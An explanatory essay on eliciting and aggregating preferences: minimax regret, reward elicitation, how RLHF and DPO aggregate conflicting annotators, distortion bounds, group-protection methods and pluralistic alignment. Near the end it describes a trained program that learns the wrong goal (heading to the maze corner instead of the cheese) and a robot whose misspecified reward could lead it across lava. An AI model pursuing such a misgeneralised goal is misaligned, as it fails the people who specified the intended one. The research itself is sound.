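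Most of their questions ask whether an option's utility is above a given number. Users can answer by choosing between that option and a gamble, as with the Cardiff ticket.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the agent knows only that hotel P is worth between 60 and 80, Q between 40 and 90, and R between 0 and 55. If the agent books P, the largest regret is 30, because P may be worth 60 and Q 90. The largest regret is 40 for Q and 90 for R, so the agent would book P for now.

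The simplest way to choose a question is to ask about the midpoint of the widest range. Each answer halves that range, so every range eventually becomes narrow, and the smallest achievable regret is never more than the widest range. With these three hotels, twelve questions are always enough to bring that regret below 5. But the first question would be about R, which cannot be better than P whatever the answer.

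In the method Boutilier and colleagues prefer, the agent considers only the current recommendation and the alternative that gives it the largest regret, here P and Q. Q has the wider range, so the agent asks whether Q is worth more than 65. If not, P's largest regret falls to 5. If so, the agent switches to Q, whose largest regret is now 15. The agent would then ask whether Q is worth more than 77.5, but a no would leave the largest regret at 15.

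A test of the methods used a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, too many to compare one by one. The program first finds the best car against a short list of rivals, then searches for the rival that would cause the most regret and adds it to the list. It repeats this until no rival causes more regret than those already listed. In one run, 63 rivals were enough.

The largest regret was initially about 18% of the value of the best car. Across 45 simulated users, the preferred method reduced it to an average of under 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. Halving the widest range did much worse because it used questions on cars that nobody could rent. Limiting the program to five seconds of computing per question, instead of an average of 83, made almost no difference.

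Boutilier and colleagues admit that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary consumer, though not for a high-stakes decision. They also think the usual complaint that minimax regret is too cautious matters less here, because a few questions bring the regret so low. That argument is convincing if the user answers enough questions, but if the user stops after five, the recommendation still depends heavily on the criterion.

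### Unknown rewards over many steps

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the same idea to sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, the chooser picks an action in each state. The action brings a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies the action for every state. In this paper, the chooser knows the probabilities but not the rewards, so each possible reward function is a utility type.

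A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later rewards counting for less. Like expected utility, this value is linear in the unknown numbers, which here are the rewards. To choose which reward to ask about, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy or its strongest rival collects that reward, then pick the reward with the highest product. They weight by how often a reward is collected because a reward that neither policy collects cannot affect their comparison.

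In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 and used the rest to prove that the policy was good. By the end, the ranges of the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. A strategy of halving the widest range reduced the total width to 16%, but it reduced regret more slowly because it gave less information about the rewards that affected the choice of policy.

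A second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. With the regret-based method, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the questions covered only 12% of the combinations. Questions based on maximin policies covered 68% and led to worse policies. After the first few questions, the regret-based method also achieved a higher worst-case value, even though maximin policies are designed to maximise that value.

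### When every type is real

One question can remove the travel agent's regret of 3, which comes from not knowing the client's preferences. The council's largest regret from choosing D is also 3, but it comes from a conflict between residents and remains even if the council knows every entry in the table. No answer rules out a resident, so a council that kept asking until the regret fell below 2 would never stop.

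Questions can still help the council fill in the table. Suppose it uses maximin and knows every entry except the third resident's utility for A, which could be anything from 1 to 6. Without asking, it can guarantee 4 by choosing C. If it asks whether A is worth more than 5 to the third resident and the answer is yes, A guarantees more than 5. The answer narrows the range of one entry in the third column, but the council must still include that column when it applies maximin.

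The residents can also have a reason to lie. If the third resident's true utility for A is 5.5, they prefer A to C and have no reason to hide it. If it is 4.5, they prefer C, but A is still the maximin choice if they honestly answer no and then give the exact value when the council asks. They can keep C as the choice by claiming that A is worth only 1.

### Wrong answers

The question about type 3 cut the agent's largest regret to 0 only because the client answered correctly. Suppose a type 3 client misunderstands the question and answers no. The agent books A and expects no regret, but the client would have been 4 points better off in C. If a type 1 client mistakenly answers yes, the agent books C and the regret is 6 points, twice the largest regret from booking D without asking.

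A wrong answer can go unnoticed. Boutilier and colleagues assume accurate answers, and none of their methods includes a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones. Suppose an investor's true utility for 50 is 0.72, and they wrongly indicate that it is above 0.75. Every later question concerns numbers above 0.75, so the investor truthfully answers "lower" each time, and the range closes in on 0.75. The answers look consistent, even though the wrong one permanently ruled out the true function.

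Many researchers still assume error-free answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that there is a single true utility function and that answers are given and recorded without mistakes. It also describes an earlier method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair, which allows a limited number of wrong answers by giving each answer a variable that can reverse it. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) also considers allowing a fixed share of answers to be wrong.

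Another approach, used in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023), is to loosen every inequality slightly and limit the total loosening to a fixed allowance. A larger allowance keeps more functions in the set, which lowers the guarantee. With an allowance of 0.05, the investor's u(50) might be as high as 0.75, and investing half would guarantee a gain of about 0.019 instead of 0.0625. The guarantee falls by 0.05 times 0.875, the multiplier on the first answer, so the multipliers also show which mistakes would lower the guarantee most. Above an allowance of about 0.071, investing half no longer guarantees any gain. If either answer could be completely wrong, the investor would again keep all the money, because u(50) could again be almost 1.

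*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) reports a trial of Vayanos and colleagues' method with people recruited online, who compared ways of prioritising COVID-19 patients. The method allowed for inconsistent answers up to a threshold. The threshold is hard to set, because a low one may exclude the true utility function and a high one makes the answers nearly useless.

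### Wrong models

A person's answers can be inconsistent because of errors or because their utility depends on their circumstances. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes the two. For example, a client may prefer a beach hotel in January and a mountain hotel in July. Both answers are correct, but no single utility function over hotels fits them.

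The assumed form of the utility function may also be wrong. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tests five models of how people judge budgets that differ from their ideal, comparing two models in each ten-question poll. In 58.2% of cases, a participant's answers were inconsistent with both models. Small differences in utility do not seem to explain this, because more than half of the participants remained inconsistent even when the two budgets' utilities differed by more than 15%. But the polls deliberately used questions on which the models disagreed, so the models may predict ordinary choices better.

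*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives an example in which the set of possible utility functions can exclude the one that describes a person, even though all the person's answers are correct. The person follows cumulative prospect theory, judging gains and losses from a reference point and distorting probabilities, but the modeller assumes expected utility.

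Allais's pattern shows how this can happen. No single utility function fits someone who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A program that treated one of these answers as a mistake could make the set non-empty again, but every function in it would contradict something the person really prefers.

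## Choosing the behaviour of an AI system for people who differ

In the last section, the questions went to one client at a time. The developers of a language model, a program that writes text in reply to requests, instead question many people at once, often ask each very little, and then usually release one model for everybody. These people want different things from the model, so the developers face the council's problem as well as the travel agent's.

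### Fitting one reward to many people

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give every response a score, or reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts which response people pick. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking y over z is

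P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. This produces a policy, which here means a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

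The formula describes one person whose choices are somewhat noisy. If there are several types of annotator, each with their own reward function, a single r generally cannot reproduce their combined choices. The fitting procedure still returns an r, so it settles the disagreements between types by some rule, even if nobody chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that this rule is in effect a Borda count, a voting method that here scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins.

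Suppose the fitted model predicts that a response wins fewer comparisons than it did. Raising its reward would improve the fit. At the best fit, every response's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted share, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their actual share of wins.

Suppose the four options in our table are responses, the three types are equally common, and every annotator picks the response with the higher utility, tossing a coin for ties. If the annotators see all four responses equally often, and we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, A's share of wins is 0.63, C's 0.58, D's 0.46 and B's 0.33. A also has the highest average utility. Now suppose type 3 cares ten times as much, so its utilities are 10, 40, 50 and 30. C's average utility is now 20.3 and A's is 9.7, but the annotators'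 choices stay the same, so the fitted reward still ranks A first.

Real annotators are less consistent, and their mistakes partly show how much they care, because people choose more consistently when they care more. But once someone always chooses the same option, caring more can't make them more consistent, so Siththaranjan and his co-authors find that the Borda count still tends to give extreme utilities too little weight. In their example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US government grants for students in need, and the fitted reward does not reflect how much they care.

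The result also depends on which responses the annotators see. If B makes up seven in ten of the responses shown and each of the others one in ten, C's share of wins rises to 0.73 and A's only to 0.65. Nobody's tastes have changed, but the fitted reward now ranks C first because C beats B more often than A does. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with two types and three responses in which showing one response 4% of the time instead of 2% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher. The problem remains even with infinitely many comparisons.

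Another of their examples concerns the length of summaries. One type gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, a second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others. DPO therefore ranks it first, even though only the third type likes it best, and only slightly.

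*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, describes many machine learning systems as making social choices in this way, often without anyone examining the values involved. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule behind RLHF differently. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features and that the training requests resemble the later ones. If the model then chooses its answers with the probabilities given by the fitted formula, its effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if someone drew an annotator at random for each request and followed that person's choice. Type 3 would then get C over A a third of the time. However, developers usually push the model further towards high rewards, which amplifies the majority's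 choice.

### How far the result can fall short of the best average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility that any single lottery over responses can give, divided by the average utility of the lottery that a method learns from comparisons. In the example where type 3 cares ten times as much, a method that selects A has a distortion of 20.3/9.7, or about 2.1.

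They put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that someone picks a response that is better by d with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

The guarantee is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10, so it gets worse as annotators more reliably pick the response they prefer. When β is 10, most people pick that response nearly every time whether they care a lot or moderately, so the comparisons no longer show who cares a lot.

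One method reaches this limit as the amount of data grows. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not fit a reward. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in more than half of the comparisons. The proof that this limits distortion uses the shape of the choice curve. Suppose a person gets utility u from the learned lottery's response and v from the best lottery's response. The probability that they pick the first minus the probability that they pick the second is never more than

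(β/2)u − mv, where m = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1).

The first number, β/2, is the slope of the curve where the two responses are equally good, and m is its average slope over the whole range. The left side averages at least zero over all users, because the best lottery does not beat the learned one. So β/2 times the learned lottery's average utility is at least m times the best lottery's average utility. Dividing gives the formula above.

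Gölz and his co-authors find that RLHF has higher distortion than NLHF even when the policy may be any lottery, and exponentially higher distortion when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. If the developers do not draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. These are worst cases, and a particular population may lose much less.

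### Learning the average

A developer who wants to maximise average reward needs to know more than how often each response wins. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between responses x and y, so each is picked half the time. In a second population, a fifth of people pick x 98% of the time and the rest pick it 38% of the time, so x again wins half the comparisons. Anonymous single comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two populations. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, x and y have equal average reward in the first population, while x is better by about 0.4 on average in the second, because a fifth of people prefer x by 3.9 and the rest prefer y by only 0.5.

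A second answer from the same person can distinguish the two populations. If everyone repeats the comparison, 50% of people in the first population give the same answer twice, compared with about 62% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such information to correct DPO approximately. Their method pairs each comparison with another by the same annotator, which gives some information about how much people differ.

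They also study the case in which every type of annotator judges every pair of responses. With enough data, one training rule finds the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. They prove that any such rule that trains the policy directly must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, which takes more training and storage.

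Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suggest timing how long annotators take to choose between two responses. They use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two responses accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold on one side. The larger the difference in utility, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better response and the sooner the person answers. Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a number that depends on how long the person took, and average the results. If all annotators share the same threshold, this average approaches the true average difference in utility, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

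The threshold is also unknown, but the method can estimate it from the distribution of response times, particularly those of the fastest answers. In tests on simulated data and on choices between payments at different times, the method did as well as one that was given the threshold, while the method that ignored response times had a bias that more data did not remove. Developers do not normally record response times in such data, though doing so would take little effort.

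The assumption that annotators share a threshold is the weak point. An annotator who reads carefully before answering has a higher threshold, and anyone who assumes equal thresholds will mistake that care for a lack of strong feelings. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal thresholds in an appendix.

### Whether learned rewards can be compared

The average needs a common unit between types, and maximin also needs common levels. Comparisons can't provide common levels, because they leave each type's zero free. Adding 10 to all of type 3's rewards doesn't change the differences between them, so the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula stay the same. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses this to set each user's average reward under the starting model to zero without affecting any predicted choice. Multiplying type 3's rewards by 10 does change the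 probabilities, because type 3 would then choose more consistently. Comparisons therefore fix the unit if we assume that all types are equally consistent when the same amount is at stake.

Shirali and colleagues look for ways of combining the types' rewards that rank responses the same under every set of reward functions that fits the data. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) do this. This agrees with the earlier result of d'Aspremont and Gevers that comparable units without comparable levels lead to adding up utilities. The requirement rules out maximin and the Nash product, because adding a constant to one type's utilities can change their rankings. Maximin, for example, switched from C to A when we added 10 to type 3's utilities. Among the weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues favour equal weight for every person, since anything else would need a strong justification.

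Their result covers only rules that score a response by the types' rewards for that response. It does not cover minimax regret, which also uses each type's reward for its favourite response. Regrets do not depend on where the zero of each type's reward scale is set, so a developer who wants protection against the worst case could apply minimax regret to learned rewards. But a language model can choose from every possible text, so nobody can be sure of having found each type's favourite.

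The common unit is also unreliable. If type 3's annotators hurry and click carelessly, their choices will look like those of people with little at stake, and the fitted rewards for type 3 will differ only slightly from one another. A developer who averages rewards across types will then give type 3 too little weight, even after fitting a separate reward to each type.

### Protecting the worst-off group

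In 2024, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, the origin of most later worst-case methods. They prove an impossibility result for training on a single reward. Roughly, the more a group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and the smaller its share of the data, the further the resulting policy must fall short for that group. Their algorithm sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the group whose reward best explains their choices and then refitting each group's reward. It then trains one policy to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups.

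In experiments with language models, MaxMin-RLHF improved win rates by more than 16% on average over ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making majority groups worse off. A win rate measures how often one response beats another, so it doesn't depend on where each group's reward scale has its zero, but the training objective does. If one group's learned rewards are all 10 points lower than another's, the algorithm will treat the first group as worst off whatever the policy does, and the comparisons can't show whether this is right.

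Some later methods are meant to protect groups without comparing levels of reward. One minimises the largest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so it does not matter where each group's reward scale has its zero. However, a group whose choices are predicted poorly does not necessarily get a poor outcome. If one group picks at random between two options, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.69 for it, while the loss for a perfectly consistent group can be close to zero. Training may then focus on the group that has no preferences to satisfy.

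Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set a zero for each person's welfare by measuring it as the gain over choosing between the two responses at random. The developer sets a floor for each person and maximises total welfare subject to those floors. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under random choice. Setting the highest floor that everyone can reach at once gives maximin.

We can apply the same idea to our hotels by using a random choice among the four as the baseline, which is worth 6.25, 6.5 and 3.25 to the three types. A then gives them gains of 3.75, 2.5 and −2.25, and C gives −2.25, 0.5 and 1.75. A has the highest total but harms type 3, and C harms type 1. If we set a floor of zero on each type's gain, the best lottery has a 7/16 chance of A and a 9/16 chance of C, which leaves type 3 exactly at its floor. We would reach the same lottery by maximising a weighted sum in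 which type 3 counts twice as much as each of the others, if we broke the resulting tie between A and C with these probabilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that a binding floor acts as extra weight for the person it protects, so the designer is still maximising a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Maximin on these gains chooses A with probability 0.4, compared with only 0.1 on the original numbers, and guarantees everyone a gain of 0.15. Adding a constant to one type's utilities no longer changes the result, but changing the list of hotels now does. If we add the incinerator from earlier, worth (−10, −10, 0), random choice becomes much worse for types 1 and 2, and the probability of A falls to 0.14. For a language model, this means that a group's protection depends on how bad the other responses in the comparisons are for that group.

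Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the recorded preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model responses. Without floors, some people did worse than under random choice, whether the policy maximised total welfare, followed RLHF or drew annotators at random. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but higher floors lowered average welfare. Most of that loss came from a few people whose floors were binding.

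If the system follows the preferences of an annotator drawn at random, nobody gains by lying about their own. In the worst case, however, a few people care strongly about something and almost everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, and this method can then lose nearly all the welfare that a better policy would achieve. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their data on language models, kidney allocation, food donations or trolley problems, and the loss there was limited.

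The table below lists what each method compares between groups and what it has to assume.

| Method | What it compares | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO on pooled data | Shares of comparisons won | The choice of responses that annotators see |
| Average of separate rewards | Differences in reward | Equally consistent groups |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Levels of reward | Equally consistent groups and a common zero |
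| Minimising the largest loss | Errors in predicted choices | Equally predictable groups |
| Welfare floors | Gains over random choice | Equally consistent groups and a fair baseline |

### Leaving the choice to someone else

A developer can also avoid picking one criterion by offering several efficient policies. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods such as Panacea, CLP and MO-ODPO, which train a model for several objectives together. With many of these methods, the model takes a list of weights as an extra input, so users can change the trade-off between, say, helpfulness and caution without retraining it.

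If the weights multiply the objectives' rewards, the limits on weighted sums described earlier apply. In our table, no positive weights select D, which matters to a user who needs every response to be tolerable.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit several reward functions to anonymous comparisons and train a policy on each. They require that if, say, 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight score it higher. A small set of reward functions is enough, and the number needed for a given average error does not depend on the number of annotators. They also show that the developer can remove reward functions that conflict with nearly everyone's preferences without losing much accuracy.

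The reward functions need not correspond to real groups, because many different populations could have produced the same percentages. The developer still has to decide how to use the policies. The system could show responses from all of them, draw one policy at random in proportion to its weight, or let each user pick a policy, which is the only option that lets the user settle the trade-off.

Sometimes the developer does not need to know the user's type. If the travel agent can show the client both A and C, types 1 and 2 will pick A and type 3 will pick C, so the three types get 10, 9 and 5. No single hotel does as well. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies systems like this, in which an algorithm offers a short list and a person makes the final choice but may misjudge the options.

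In one example, Alice has three routes to choose from. The first is best for her, but she has a 10% chance of mistaking the second for the best. If a map application offers only the first and third, she always picks the first. An application that wrongly ranked the third route above the second would therefore help her more than one that shared her ranking.

Song and colleagues compare two aims for an algorithm that serves several types of user: maximising average utility, and "uplift", which means making every type better off than it would be without the algorithm. Maximising the average never requires a random algorithm, but in some cases only a random one achieves uplift. Uplift depends only on whether each type does better than its own baseline, so it does not require comparing utility between types.

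### When separate policies remove the conflict

If the system can recognise each user's type, it can always give types 1 and 2 response A and type 3 response C. Average utility is then 8, compared with 6.67 for the best single response, and nobody has a reason to lie about their type. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that distortion can then fall below 1, because it compares the policy with the best single lottery for everyone. In their example, two equally common types value two responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any single lottery gives an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that recognises the types gives 1.

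A developer may know only that a user belongs to certain groups, which may overlap. For example, a user may be both under 30 and a doctor, and the best response for people under 30 may not be the best for doctors. Training a separate policy for every combination is rarely possible, since twenty groups can form more than a million combinations.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that keeps a lottery over responses for each group. When a user arrives, the method combines the lotteries of that user's groups, then updates them after the user makes a comparison. With enough data, no single lottery beats the resulting policy by more than a small margin among the members of any group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

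The argument used for NLHF then gives every group the same limit on distortion that NLHF gives the whole population. Each group's benchmark is its own best lottery, so the method doesn't require comparing how well off different groups are. The limit is much lower for groups whose members agree. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

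They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare by the ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the new method, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. This means the best single lottery for that group would have raised its average rating by 8% over the new method and by 28% over NLHF.

Kang notes that some studies found fully personal policies better than a shared policy, while others found that a shared policy did as well or better. Kang explains these mixed results for methods that learn a set of features common to all users and a separate list of weights for each user. Such methods learn quickly only if the users' tastes together cover every feature that could change somebody's best response. Without that coverage, the total loss during learning keeps growing instead of staying below a fixed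 limit.

Other obstacles are unrelated to learning. A hospital's rule for allocating kidneys affects every patient on the list, so patients cannot each have their own rule. The same applies to the council's empty plot. Even when a response affects only the person who asked, Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A company may also be unable to test thousands of policies before release.

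### Measuring average, worst-off and Nash welfare together

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups and train one policy for each, to reduce the number of policies that need testing. Medical exoskeletons, for example, need safety checks that would be impractical to repeat for every user's own control program. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting each group's reward. Every user also has a slight influence on the rewards of the other groups, so that small groups don't rely on very few labels.

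Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking or running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, scored from 0 to 1, and users differed only in the weights. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movements, depending on the robot, as good or bad. In some runs, the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

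They then measured the average utility of all users, the average utility of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does. With three or five groups and accurate labels, the method scored highest on all three measures for every robot. It did better than a single policy for everyone. It also did better than a separate policy for each user, because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn one person's reward reliably. These results mostly held when mistakes were added to the labels.

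The measures sometimes gave conflicting results for less successful versions of the method. The table below shows three versions for one of the robots, a single hopping leg. The shared encoder is a component that learns to describe movements from all users' data before it is given any labels. Each figure is an average of the results with two, three and five groups.

| Version | Average | Worst-off 30% | Geometric mean |
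|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder, no influence across groups | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.672 |
| Encoder only | 0.747 | 0.553 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |

Adding the encoder alone raised the average and the geometric mean but lowered the utility of the worst-off users by 0.011. This drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who reported only the average would not have noticed it.

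The experiment provides little evidence about which criterion to use for a shared policy. Every version trained its policies to maximise a group's learned reward rather than worst-off or Nash welfare, and Kim and colleagues calculated the three measures afterwards. They could do so because they had written the users' utility functions themselves, on a common scale with a common zero. With real people, they would first have to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

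### One principal with an unknown reward

An AI system may also serve a single person, its principal, whose reward function it does not know. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), is an early example of cautious planning for this case. A designer who has not thought of lava writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings they had in mind. Many possible true rewards would explain the written one equally well, and lava is harmless under some and disastrous under others. The robot samples several of these rewards and takes the route with the best worst case across them, which avoids the lava.

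This use of maximin also requires a fixed zero point for each reward. Suppose a short route across the lava is worth 10 if lava is harmless and −50 if it is not, while a detour is worth 8 either way. Maximin selects the detour, but if we subtract 100 from the value of both routes in the harmless case, it selects the short route. The robot therefore has to measure each reward from a reference point, such as the value of staying where it is. Minimax regret does not need a reference point and selects the detour in both versions.

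In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues applied minimax regret to a related problem in training. Suppose a program should learn to find cheese in a maze, but the cheese is in the top corner of 999 mazes out of 1,000. A program that always goes to the corner scores almost as well on average as one that looks for the cheese, so training for the average may produce either. But the program that always goes to the corner has a high maximum regret, because it fails completely in the one remaining maze. They prove that a program pursuing the wrong goal in this way can come close to the best possible average score, but not to the smallest possible maximum regret. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, training on mazes chosen for high regret was more robust than training on random ones, though it did not always succeed.

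The worst case here is the worst maze rather than the worst utility function. The trainer has to know the intended reward in every maze to calculate the regret, so the method can stop a program from learning the wrong goal but can't be used to find out which goal is right.
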